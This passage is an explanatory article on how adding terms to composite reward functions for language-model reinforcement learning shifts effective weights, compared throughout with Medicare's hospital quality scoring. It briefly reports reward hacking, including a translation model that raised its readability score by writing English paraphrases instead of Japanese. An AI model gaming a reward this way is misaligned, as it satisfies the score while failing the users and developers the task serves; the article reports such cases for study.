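# How adding a new term to a composite reward changes what a model learns

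## What is a composite reward, and why compare it with a hospital score?

A composite reward is a single number that combines several scores and that a model is trained to increase. Developers use such rewards to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Each score, called a *term*, measures something like whether an answer is correct, how long it is, whether it is safe or whether users like it. Developers often add terms, usually because they have noticed a fault that the existing terms don't prevent. A new term can fix the fault and also change behavior that was already right.

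In a small example from *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), researchers trained a model to work from material in its prompt and scored each answer against a rubric, a list of written criteria. Accuracy on a benchmark called CL-bench rose from 22.8 to 24.6, but the model's reasoning also became much longer, so they added a length penalty. The penalty began at 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and grew until it cancelled the entire reward at 16,000. The reasoning shrank to a median of about 4,000 tokens, and accuracy fell to 20.9, lower than before reinforcement learning, even though the rubric had stayed the same. This is one penalty on one benchmark, and a gentler one might have reduced accuracy less.

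Health care has a longer record of this kind of change. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. Since October 2012, its Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (HVBP) program has adjusted payments to hospitals according to a composite quality score, and Medicare has repeatedly changed the score's contents and weights.

### How a reward changes a language model

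A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one. Reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. This repeats with new prompts, often for thousands of rounds.

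Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the goal that these methods share as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta(\tau)}[R(\tau)]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\tau$ for a prompt with its response, $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of that response and $R(\tau)$ for its reward. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average reward. In the basic setup $R$ is one number per response, so that number has to reflect everything the designer cares about. If two responses to the same prompt have the same total reward, training weights them equally, even if one earned its total by being right and the other by being short.

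The usual way to get several scores into one number is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Each $r_i$ is a term, and each $w_i$ is its nominal weight, the multiplier the designer gives it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the same formula for rubrics, with one term for each criterion. Often one term, called the primary term, scores the main task, typically correctness, and the others are auxiliary terms.

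### Where the terms come from

For mathematics and programming, the primary term usually comes from an automatic checker. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's account of training its first reasoning model, describes two such checkers. One compares the model's final answer with a reference solution, using algebra software to accept equivalent expressions. The other runs the model's code against 20 tests.

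Most requests to a chatbot have no reference solution. For these, developers often use a reward model, a separate network trained on pairs of responses to give the preferred one a higher score. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 such pairs, and another for safety, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Another language model judged each helpfulness pair four times to determine which response was preferred. Users give a more direct signal when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

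Rubrics fall in between. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a project on models that search the web and write long reports, every question has its own weighted criteria, and a judge model scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.

The remaining terms are usually simple rules about format and length. A format rule might require the reasoning to sit between two tags. The length rule in *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) gives the highest reward at a target length and no reward beyond twice that length, while Magistral's penalizes only responses close to the maximum length. Format rules aren't always necessary. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, cites a finding that models rewarded only for accuracy quickly learn the desired format if the prompt asks for it well.

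### Some published recipes

Magistral's recipe is unusually explicit about its numbers. A response with the right format earns 0.1, a correct answer adds 0.9, and keeping the problem, the reasoning and the answer in one language adds another 0.1. The length penalty takes off at most 0.1. Leaving that penalty aside, the totals work out like this:

| Response | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, well formatted, one language | 1.1 |
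| Correct, well formatted, mixed languages | 1.0 |
| Wrong, well formatted, one language | 0.2 |
| Correct, but badly formatted | 0 |

The last row is not a plain sum, because a response that breaks the format rules gets no further grading. *Rufus-Air* (2026) is also an exception, because its length penalty lowers an overlong response's score only when the reward model's score was positive.

DeepSeek built up its reward in stages. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version, was trained on a reward that weighted accuracy and format equally. It reasoned well but mixed English and Chinese, so for the next version the company added a term equal to the share of words in the intended language. Performance dropped slightly, but DeepSeek kept the term because people found the result easier to read. A later stage added the helpfulness and safety models, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. *DeepSeek-R1*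 warns that more steps on preference-based scores may lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure.

Smaller projects build their rewards the same way. *EAPO* (2026) trains a question-answering model on four weighted terms: format, overlap in wording with a reference answer, similarity in meaning to that answer, and a judge model's rating of the reasoning. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which concerns decisions about hospital patients, adds together a clinical rubric, a format term and a tag term, each with a weight of one, so good clinical judgment and correct formatting nominally count the same.

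### From reward to advantage

A reward of 0.9 means little on its own. On an easy problem it may be ordinary, and on a hard one exceptional. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, deals with this by comparing each response with others to the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the response's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

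$G$ is the number of responses in the group (64 in DeepSeekMath, 16 in DeepSeek-R1), and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.

Suppose a model gives four answers to a math problem, and the reward has a single term, correctness, worth 1 or 0. If only the first answer is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If two of the four were right, each right answer would get +1 and each wrong one −1, so a right answer is reinforced more strongly when right answers are rare. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is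 zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so Mistral discarded such groups.

If the checker gives 10 for a right answer instead of 1, the mean becomes 2.5 and the standard deviation 4.3, but the advantages don't change. A term's nominal weight therefore has no effect when it is the only term in the reward, and starts to matter when a second term is added.

Many recipes also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. Mistral left this penalty out.

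### How Medicare scores a hospital

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, uses Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (HVBP) to adjust what it pays for hospital stays. The underlying payment system covers about 3,100 hospitals, according to CMS's *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program*. Each year the agency withholds 2 percent of every participating hospital's base payments and then, as CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) explains, pays the entire amount back as incentives. IHA's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary*, a hospital association's guide to the new rules, puts the pool at roughly $1.9 billion for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

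In the hospital score, the counterpart of a reward term is a measure, such as the share of pneumonia patients who survive for 30 days. According to Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024), a hospital starts to earn points for achievement at about 84.5 percent survival and gets the full 10 points at 87.7 percent. CMS bases both marks on hospitals' results in an earlier period. For most measures, the lower mark is the median hospital's result and the upper is the average among the best tenth. A hospital can also earn up to 9 points for improving on its own record, and CMS counts the higher of the two scores.

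CMS groups the measures into domains, and the domain weights sum to 100 percent. For fiscal year 2027 they are equal:

| Domain | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical outcomes | 25% | 30-day survival for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease and bypass surgery; complications of hip and knee replacement |
| Person and community engagement | 25% | A patient survey on communication, cleanliness, quiet, discharge information and the hospital overall |
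| Safety | 25% | Infections that patients catch in the hospital; treatment of sepsis |
| Efficiency and cost reduction | 25% | Medicare spending per patient |

Within each domain, CMS adds up the points and expresses them as a percentage of the maximum. It then multiplies each domain score by its weight and adds the results to get a Total Performance Score. A hospital with domain scores of 60, 40, 50 and 20 gets 0.25 × (60 + 40 + 50 + 20), or 42.5. This is again a weighted sum, but a measure's weight depends on how many others share its domain. Spending has a domain to itself, while pneumonia survival shares one with five other measures. For a hospital that reports all six, pneumonia survival makes up about 4 percent of the total and spending 25 percent.

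The program was much simpler at first. *Association between value-based purchasing score and hospital characteristics* (Borah, Rock and colleagues, 2012) describes the original design, which had 12 measures of whether staff followed recommended steps and 8 from the patient survey, with 1 percent of payments at stake. The paper's scores for 2,491 hospitals, calculated from earlier data, averaged 47 and ranged from 2 to 99.

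The last step turns the score into money. Under the governing regulation, which eCFR's *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts* reproduces, the percentage that a hospital earns back is proportional to its total score, and the payments together must use up the pool. Those two conditions settle the outcome. If $S$ is a hospital's score and $\bar{S}$ the average across hospitals, weighted by their base payments, then

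$$\text{net change in base payments} = 2\% \times \frac{S - \bar{S}}{\bar{S}}$$

A hospital that scores 20 percent above the average gains 0.4 percent, and one that scores zero loses the full 2 percent. If every hospital's score rose by 10 percent, no payment would change.

### Why compare the two

The Medicare formula resembles GRPO's. Both subtract the group's average and then divide, GRPO by the spread of the rewards and Medicare by the average itself. In both designs, someone who wants good answers or good care picks several scores that capture it imperfectly, adds them into one total, and applies pressure to raise that total. In both, scores can also stop distinguishing between the answers or hospitals being compared. Mistral discards groups in which every answer earns the same reward, and the regulation lets CMS drop a measure as "topped out" when hospitals' performance on it is "so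 high and unvarying" that it no longer separates them.

Hospitals and language models differ in ways that limit what one case can prove about the other. A hospital's managers can read the formula, work out which measure is cheapest to improve and decide that 2 percent isn't worth the trouble. (Whether they changed their care at all is an empirical question.) A language model doesn't make such decisions, because the training algorithm changes its parameters directly. Feedback is also far slower for hospitals. Some of the deaths that count toward payments in fiscal year 2027 happened in the summer of 2022. So we can't use the hospital record to predict how strongly a model will react to a new term. But the record does show what goes wrong with composite scores over many years and revisions, and it raises three concerns in particular: dilution, the choice of weights and neglected qualities.

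Dilution happens when adding a term to a total of fixed size reduces the influence of the existing terms. HVBP's domain weights must sum to 100 percent, so when Medicare added a spending domain, its share had to come from the other domains. The weights in a language model's reward don't need to have a fixed sum, and Magistral's positive terms add up to as much as 1.1. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which keeps the overall size of the signal roughly constant however many terms the reward has. A new term can therefore reduce the old terms' influence even when their nominal weights stay the same.

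Choosing weights means deciding how much of one good thing to give up for another, and round numbers can obscure that decision. Weighting four domains at 25 percent each makes a hospital's spending count six times as much as its pneumonia survival, even though the equal weights look neutral. The equal weights in *CLR-voyance* likewise raise the question of how much clinical judgment should count relative to formatting.

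A composite score also leaves some qualities out. The fiscal year 2027 total includes survival after a heart attack but not after a stroke, so a hospital could get much better or worse at keeping stroke patients alive without directly changing its clinical outcomes score. Magistral's reward covers format, correctness, length and language, so a correct answer with a muddled explanation earns as much as one with a clear explanation.

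## Why does a term's weight not say how much it counts?

A nominal weight multiplies a term's score, but training depends on how total scores differ between responses. If all 16 responses to a prompt earn a format bonus, the bonus raises every total equally and disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average, whether it was worth 0.1 or 10. A term counts for more when responses differ more on it. Its effective weight is how much of the difference in total scores it accounts for.

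The usual measure of these differences is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For a weighted sum of terms,

$$\text{Var}(r) = \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j \,\text{Cov}(r_i, r_j)$$

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two terms tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. A term's covariance with itself is its variance. Collecting everything that involves term $i$ gives its effective weight:

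$$e_i = \frac{w_i^2 \,\text{Var}(r_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_i w_j \,\text{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\text{Var}(r)}$$

These shares sum to one. The designer chooses only the weights, but the variances and covariances come from the model's responses and change as it learns.

### A worked example

Suppose a reward adds two independent yes-or-no terms, correct format and correct answer, each worth one point. A term with success rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so at 50 percent success each term has a variance of 0.25 and accounts for half of the total variance. Then the model learns to get the format right 95 percent of the time, while correct answers stay at 50 percent. The weights are unchanged, but the format term's variance falls to 0.0475, and its share of the total falls to 0.0475/(0.0475 + 0.25), or 16 percent.

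A designer who notices this might halve the weight of the answer term. The formula squares the weights, so this cuts the term's variance to a quarter of what it was, to 0.0625, and the format's share rises only to 43 percent. Equal shares would need a weight of about 0.44, and the required weight would change as soon as either success rate moved.

Even when formatting has a small share, the pressure to format correctly grows again if failures become more common. With the original weights, if correct formatting fell to 80 percent, its variance would rise to 0.16 and its share to 39 percent.

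Correlation between terms can matter as much as their spread. Suppose three terms have equal weights and equal variances, and the third is uncorrelated with the other two. If the first two always agree because they measure nearly the same thing, together they account for 80 percent of the total reward's variance, and the third accounts for 20 percent. If the first two are exact opposites, such as a point for a long answer and a point for a short one, they cancel, and the third accounts for all of the variance.

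Averages over many prompts can also mislead, because GRPO compares responses one prompt at a time. Suppose a correct answer earns 0.9 and keeping to one language earns 0.1, roughly as in Magistral's recipe. The model writes four correct answers, one of which mixes languages. The rewards are 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9, and GRPO gives the mixed answer an advantage of −1.73, the same as it would give a single wrong answer among three right ones. So on prompts that the model always solves, the language term alone determines the advantages, even though it has only a tenth of the nominal weight.

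### How a statistical model weighted hospital measures

Medicare once used the correlations between measures to set some of the weights in its hospital star ratings. These ratings, which are separate from HVBP, have given each hospital one to five stars since July 2016 to help patients compare hospitals. YNHHSC/CORE's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019), a consultation paper by the Yale research center that developed the ratings for CMS, explains the original method. The method sorted 57 measures into seven groups. CMS fixed the group weights at 22 percent each for mortality, safety, readmissions and patient experience, and 4 percent each for three groups about processes of care. Within each group, a latent variable model determined how much each measure counted.

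Such a model treats every hospital as having one hidden level of, say, safety, which all the safety measures reflect imperfectly. In its standard form,

$$x_{hk} = \mu_k + \lambda_k q_h + \varepsilon_{hk}$$

Here $x_{hk}$ is hospital $h$'s score on measure $k$, $\mu_k$ is the measure's average, $q_h$ is the hidden quality and $\varepsilon_{hk}$ is error. The loading $\lambda_k$ shows how closely the measure follows the hidden quality. Measures that moved together or covered many patients got high loadings. CMS used the same loadings for all hospitals and re-estimated them for every release.

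This makes sense if a group's measures share one underlying quality. The mortality measures did, since their strongest common factor captured about 9.5 times as much variation as the next one. For the safety measures, the ratio was only 2.3, below the guideline of 3 that CMS used.

PSI-90, one of the eight safety measures, came to dominate that group. It is a composite of ten complications that include falls, pressure ulcers and sepsis after surgery. YNHHSC/CORE put its historical loading above 0.90, with no other safety measure above 0.20. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago rebuilt the model and found that PSI-90 accounted for about 98 percent of a hospital's performance in the safety group, the Journal of AHIMA reported. CMS disputed Rush's analysis, according to Hospital Peer Review's *Medical Center Says CMS Star Ratings Miscalculated*, but the loadings in CMS's own consultation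 paper are lopsided in the same way.

PSI-90 held this position for some reason other than being the best indicator of safety. When the Yale center refitted the model to July 2018 data and weighted scores by their statistical precision instead of by patient numbers, PSI-90's loading fell from 0.88 to 0.14, while the loading for bloodstream infections rose from 0.02 to 0.33. The center couldn't identify the exact cause, but it noted that the safety measures count different things, such as patients or days on a catheter, which makes their sizes hard to compare.

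The loadings changed in 2018, after PSI-90 switched to new diagnosis codes, a completely new period of data and new weights for its own components. In the ratings that CMS prepared for July, complications of hip and knee replacement replaced PSI-90 as the most heavily weighted safety measure, although they affect far fewer patients. Chicago Booth's *A Problem with Hospital Ratings* reports that Rush dropped from five stars to three in the confidential preview, even though its data showed improvement in many areas. After hospitals protested, CMS withheld the ratings, changed how the model weighted infection measures, and published new ratings in February 2019. PSI-90 was dominant again in these ratings, and Rush had four stars.

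Rush was an extreme case. YNHHSC/CORE found that 152 of 3,630 hospitals moved by two stars or more between December 2017 and July 2018, compared with 69 of 3,600 in the previous half-year. These counts appear to use the revised method, under which PSI-90 kept the largest weight, so they may understate the changes hospitals saw in the preview. Dan Adelman of Chicago Booth describes a "knife-edge" instability in which a hospital could improve on every measure and still lose stars. Changing weights are one possible reason, and another is that stars also depend on how other hospitals do. But the changing weights left hospitals unable to tell which improvements would count.

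CMS (2020) announced that a simple average would replace the model from 2021. According to AAMC (2021), the association of US medical schools and teaching hospitals, CMS made the change because the model was hard to understand and its loadings were unpredictable. An expert panel convened by NQF (2020), a health care quality organization, also supported the change. Quality Reporting Center's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings on Care Compare* (2021) explains the new calculation. CMS turns each measure into a z-score by subtracting the average across hospitals and dividing by the standard deviation, and then averages the z-scores within each group. Each of the eight safety measures counts for 12.5 percent of the safety score. If a hospital has no PSI-90 score, the other seven count for 14.3 percent each. If a hospital reports only a few measures, any one of them can therefore change the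 score a lot. *Understanding CMS' Changes to Hospital Overall Star Ratings* (2022), from the American Hospital Association (AHA), found that ratings for such hospitals were still volatile.

### Retiring a measure that no longer separates hospitals

Z-scores can exaggerate small differences. If nearly all hospitals score between 98 and 100 percent on a measure, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns a one-point gap into a large difference. Luck and coding habits can then affect a hospital's z-score as much as the quality of its care does.

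Medicare's payment program deals with this by retiring "topped out" measures. A measure is topped out when hospitals at the 75th and 90th percentiles are statistically indistinguishable and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is no more than 0.10. CMS calculates that coefficient after excluding the most extreme hospitals at both ends. A topped-out measure becomes a candidate for removal, and if CMS removes it, the remaining measures in its domain take over its weight. In the star ratings, a broader reduction in Medicare's measures left so few in the three process groups that CMS merged them into one group worth 12 percent.

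### High-variance terms in GRPO

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved that GRPO ties a term's influence to its spread in the same way. For a very large group, the correlation between a term and the advantage is

$$\text{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the term's standard deviation (including its weight), $\sigma$ is that of the total and $X_i$ is the sum of the term's covariances with the others. For uncorrelated terms this reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$, and its square is the effective weight. In the example with format at 95 percent, the correlations are 0.40 for format and 0.92 for correct answers.

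They tested this first on a toy problem in which a small network chose repeatedly among 50 options, each with a fixed average value. Each of three reward terms gave that value plus random noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1 respectively. (The second also subtracted a tenth of the first.) GRPO was slow to learn the two quieter terms or failed to learn them at all. The same option is best on average for all three terms, so GRPO wasn't trading one goal against another. The noisiest term outweighed the more accurate ones. A term's high variance can mean that there is much to learn from it, or only that it is unreliable.

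In a second test, where the reward terms did conflict, the researchers trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One term scored accuracy (using BLEURT, which compares the translation with a reference) and the other scored readability. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. With GRPO, the readability score of a model from the Llama family rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote a simple English paraphrase instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. A judge model preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6 percent of the time. For two other models, the judge preferred the GRPO versions 66 and 53 percent of the time, but their accuracy scores also fell.

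The remedy in *MO-GRPO* is per-term normalization, which standardizes each term within the group before adding:

$$A^{\text{MO}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

With $K$ uncorrelated terms, each then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, so if there are two terms, each accounts for half the advantage's variance. The Llama model trained this way scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy, and the judge preferred its translations 68.8 percent of the time.

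Normalizing each term by its standard deviation, which is essentially the calculation Medicare adopted in 2021, makes terms count equally whether or not the designer wants that. It also erases any weight applied beforehand, because multiplying a term by ten also multiplies its standard deviation by ten. Weights therefore have to be applied after the normalization. GDPO, a 2026 method that most later work uses as its baseline, normalizes terms in the same way and then rescales their sum across the whole batch of prompts.

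### What the shared denominator does

GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not cause the imbalance between terms, as *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper expands the variance under the square root into the sum of all the covariances, as in the first formula above. In its example of four responses and three terms, one large-scale term supplies 91.1 percent of that sum, even though it is only weakly correlated with the other two. But GRPO divides the numerator for every response in the group by the same number, so the division changes the size of the whole group's update without changing the relative weights of the terms.

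The translation experiment fits this account. Ichihara and colleagues also tried Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division. The Llama model's readability still rose, to 0.77, while its accuracy fell to 0.63. In a parallel test on Chinese, the same model's accuracy fell slightly further with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO.

The denominator does affect how much one prompt counts relative to another. *CorrGRPO* keeps the numerator but replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations, which don't depend on scale. In the earlier case of four correct answers, one with mixed languages, the mixed answer lies 0.075 below the group's average. Only one term varies, so the new denominator is 1 and the advantage stays at −0.075 instead of growing to −1.73. On a prompt where one answer of four is right and nothing else varies, the right answer gets an advantage of +0.675. The advantages on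 these two prompts therefore keep the designer's nine-to-one ratio of weights. The method doesn't rebalance terms within a group, so the large-scale term in the 91.1 percent example dominates as much as before.

Hu and colleagues tested it on programming with a seven-term reward that covered format, syntax, compiling, running, passing every test, resemblance to a reference solution and speed. Average success across four benchmarks was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than with GRPO, depending on model size. The largest model passed all tests on 24.1 percent of the LeetCode problems, up from 15.8 percent with GRPO. But fewer of its programs met the easier goal of running without errors, 80.7 percent instead of 85.5.

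### Terms that are nearly mastered or rarely active

Normalizing each term separately can magnify meaningless differences, the same problem Medicare has with topped-out measures. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four responses. Their scores on a nearly saturated term vary by a meaningless 0.05 either way, but normalization inflates those differences to 1.41, close to the 1.73 that a real improvement on the other term receives. This noise is enough to reverse the ranking of two responses.

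The proposed solution, stage-aware weighting, multiplies each term by its coefficient of variation across the batch, the same kind of statistic that CMS uses to identify topped-out measures. This added less than 3 percent to training time, while an alternative based on comparing gradients added about 160 to 190 percent. The gains were small. Accuracy at tool calling, in which a model issues structured commands to other software, rose by 0.1 to 1.0 points, and summaries improved by 0.3 to 0.6 points on a 20-point scale. The coefficient also depends on where a scale starts, so relabeling a score of 0 to 1 as 1 to 2 changes the term's weight without changing what the term measures.

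Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure saturation directly. Their method, SA-MRPO, multiplies each normalized term by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the fraction of the possible score that the model already achieves and $\gamma$ controls how strongly saturation shrinks the term. This can change whether training reinforces or discourages a response. Suppose a response has a normalized score of +1 on a term with $s = 0.95$ and −0.5 on a term with $s = 0.5$. If the scores are simply added, the total is positive and training reinforces the response, but under SA-MRPO with $\gamma$ above 0.30, the total is negative and training discourages it.

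In *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a term is active when responses to the same prompt differ on it. With four responses per prompt, a yes-or-no term at 95 percent success is active in only 19 percent of groups, compared with 88 percent for a term at 50 percent success. Per-term normalization equalizes the two only in groups where both are active, so the term at 95 percent success has a share of only 17 percent across the batch. The even split in *MO-GRPO* is a result for very large groups. The paper's density-aware method, DARA, compensates by multiplying rarely active terms by up to five.

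The two-term example makes the methods comparable. One term stays at 50 percent success, the nominal weights are equal and the groups are large. The last two columns give the effective weight of the other term, calculated from each method's formula:

| Method | What adjusts the term | Nearly mastered (95% success) | Almost always failed (5% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Nothing | 16% | 16% |
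| MO-GRPO, GDPO | Its spread within the group | 50% | 50% |
| SAW, on normalized terms | Coefficient of variation | 5% | 95% |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma$ = 0.75 | Remaining room to improve | 3% | 72% |
| DARA | How often it is active | 50%, in small groups too | 50%, in small groups too |

All of these methods give a hard term more influence than GRPO does. They differ in how they treat a term that the model has nearly mastered. SAW and SA-MRPO reduce its influence almost to zero, while DARA sustains it. Which is better depends on how serious the remaining failures are. It may be tolerable for five percent of answers to have untidy formatting, but not for five percent to give dangerous advice.

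The results follow the same division. When Wang and colleagues trained models on correctness and length, in some cases with a format term as well, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, but in 10 of them more of its responses ran over the length limit. They also compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had to learn to be brief:

| Method | Average accuracy on four math benchmarks | Average length in tokens |
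|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% | 856 |

Only SA-MRPO finished above the untrained model. Its lead over SAW is about the size of the variation between training runs, so the ranking of those two is uncertain. Both clearly beat GDPO, and their answers were about 75 percent longer.

DARA moved its models in the opposite direction. On the same 7-billion-parameter model, Zheng and colleagues used it to reach 99 percent compliance with a length limit in 50 training steps, compared with 142 for GDPO. After 50 steps, 1.1 percent of DARA's benchmark answers were too long, compared with 6.8 percent of GDPO's, but its accuracy was lower, at 56.0 percent compared with 57.5. A gentler version, which strengthens only positive advantages, had 58.3 percent accuracy, and 3.7 percent of its answers were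 too long. In a test on a smaller model, accuracy was 0.7 to 1.2 points lower when the length term's weight was fixed at five than when it could vary.

An experiment comparing GDPO and DARA directly tested what happens when a reward gains a term. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was learning tool calling from two terms, correctness and format. The experiment added a third term that limited the model's reasoning to 16 words, and left the format term's nominal weight unchanged. With GDPO, correct formatting still fell from 97.1 to 94.4 percent overall, and from 91.4 to 83.2 percent in conversations with several turns, while accuracy hardly changed. With DARA's standard version, overall formatting went from 97.6 to 97.4 percent. The experiment covers only one small model, with three training runs per method.

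## What do the old terms lose when a new one joins?

In the tool-calling experiment, correct formatting declined after a length limit was added to the reward, even though the format term kept its nominal weight. An old term can lose influence through dilution, when its share of a fixed total shrinks, or through compensation, when a good score on the new term makes up for a bad score on the old one. Both happened when Medicare added spending to its Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (HVBP) program in fiscal year 2015.

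### Medicare adds spending to the score

HVBP originally scored hospitals on quality alone. The domain weights below come from *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing* (2017), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress.

| Domain | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical processes | 70% | 45% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Patient experience | 30% | 30% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
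| Patient outcomes | – | 25% | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Safety | – | – | – | – | 20% |
| Spending | – | – | 20% | 25% | 25% |

For fiscal year 2018, CMS (2016) settled on four domains of 25 percent each, one of them spending.

The spending domain has a single measure, which adds up what Medicare pays for a patient's care from three days before admission to 30 days after discharge and adjusts for local prices and the patient's age and health. In 2015, 41 percent of hospitals scored zero because they neither spent less than the median hospital nor improved on their own record.

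Quality's total share of the score fell from 100 percent to 80. Only clinical processes lost weight, dropping from 45 percent to 20, while patient experience stayed at 30 percent and outcomes gained five percentage points.

The effect on payments was different. Medicare withheld 1.25 percent of payments in 2014 and 1.5 percent in 2015, while the median hospital's total score fell from 46.6 to 40.5. If we use the median in place of the average in the payment formula, ten extra points for clinical processes were worth about 0.12 percent of a hospital's payments in 2014 and 0.07 percent in 2015. But the value of ten extra points for patient experience rose from 0.08 percent to 0.11 percent, because Medicare withheld more and the lower median meant that each point of the total score earned a larger share of the pool.

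Falling totals don't necessarily mean worse care. HHS (2014), the department that includes CMS, recalculated the 2014 scores with the 2013 weights and got scores about two points higher.

### Who gained from the change

Anup Das of the University of Michigan and colleagues studied 2,679 hospitals that took part in both 2014 and 2015. They grouped the hospitals by spending and by quality, and compared how many in each group received bonuses before and after the change:

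| Group | Received a bonus in 2014 | Received a bonus in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Low spending | 38% | 100% |
| Medium spending | 45% | 63% |
| High spending | 47% | 35% |
| Low quality | 0% | 17% |
| High quality | 100% | 100% |

Medicare paid bonuses to 231 low-quality hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *Medicare Pays Bonuses To 231 Hospitals With Lower Quality*, their patients cost Medicare nearly $16,000 on average, about $2,300 less than patients at other hospitals that received bonuses. The 231 hospitals had higher death rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia than half of the other hospitals. They also followed recommended procedures less often, and their patients rated them lower. Das described the gap as "a small decrease in quality", though a significant one.

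The bonuses were also small, averaging 0.18 percent of payments, while hospitals with the lowest spending and highest quality received 1.40 to 1.77 percent, according to the University of Michigan's *New Medicare incentive rewards some hospitals whose quality doesn't measure up*. Das and colleagues concluded that the spending measure had achieved its main goal because hospitals with high quality and low spending gained the most.

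The 2014 total consisted only of quality scores, so a low-quality hospital almost automatically had a low total, which helps explain that year's zero. Under the new formula, the figure could rise to 17 percent without any hospital's care getting worse. CMS also added and dropped several quality measures in 2015, so the new formula may not account for the whole rise.

Hospitals often offset a bad score on spending or quality with a good score on the other, because the two are nearly unrelated. The American Hospital Association's *Not all bonuses in 2015 Hospital VBP program associated with higher quality* (2016) reports that Das and colleagues found a "weak and inconsistent association" between them. *Associations between Hospital Quality Outcomes and Medicare Spending per Beneficiary* compared spending with 15 outcome measures across 4,758 facilities and found no association in most cases.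 Many hospitals did well on one and badly on the other, so adding spending changed more bonuses than it would have if cheap hospitals had nearly always been good ones.

The change also hurt some hospitals that did well on the older measures. High-spending hospitals followed recommended procedures more often than low-spending hospitals on 7 of 12 measures, although death rates were about the same. Teaching hospitals became 9 percentage points more likely to receive a penalty, partly because they spent more.

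### How low spending made up for poor quality

No hospital with below-median quality received a bonus in 2014. GAO, which covered about 400 more hospitals than Das and colleagues, found 304 that did in 2015, 372 in 2016 and 345 in 2017, about a fifth of all hospitals with bonuses.

Two real hospitals from 2017 show how this happened:

| Domain | Weight | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
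| Clinical processes | 5% | 85 | 35 |
| Patient experience | 25% | 31 | 15 |
| Patient outcomes | 25% | 60 | 0 |
| Safety | 20% | 65 | 100 |
| Spending | 25% | 20 | 80 |
| **Total** | | **45.0** | **45.5** |

The outcomes domain measured survival after a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. Hospital B earned no points there, but finished slightly ahead of Hospital A and also received a bonus. It was 14.5 weighted points behind on quality and 15 ahead on spending. Its perfect safety score also made up for some of its poor results elsewhere, because a high score on any term in a weighted sum can offset a low score on another.

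### Missing scores gave spending more weight

Some hospitals treat too few patients for CMS to score them in every domain. CMS then spreads the missing weight over the remaining domains in proportion:

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{scored}} w_j}$$

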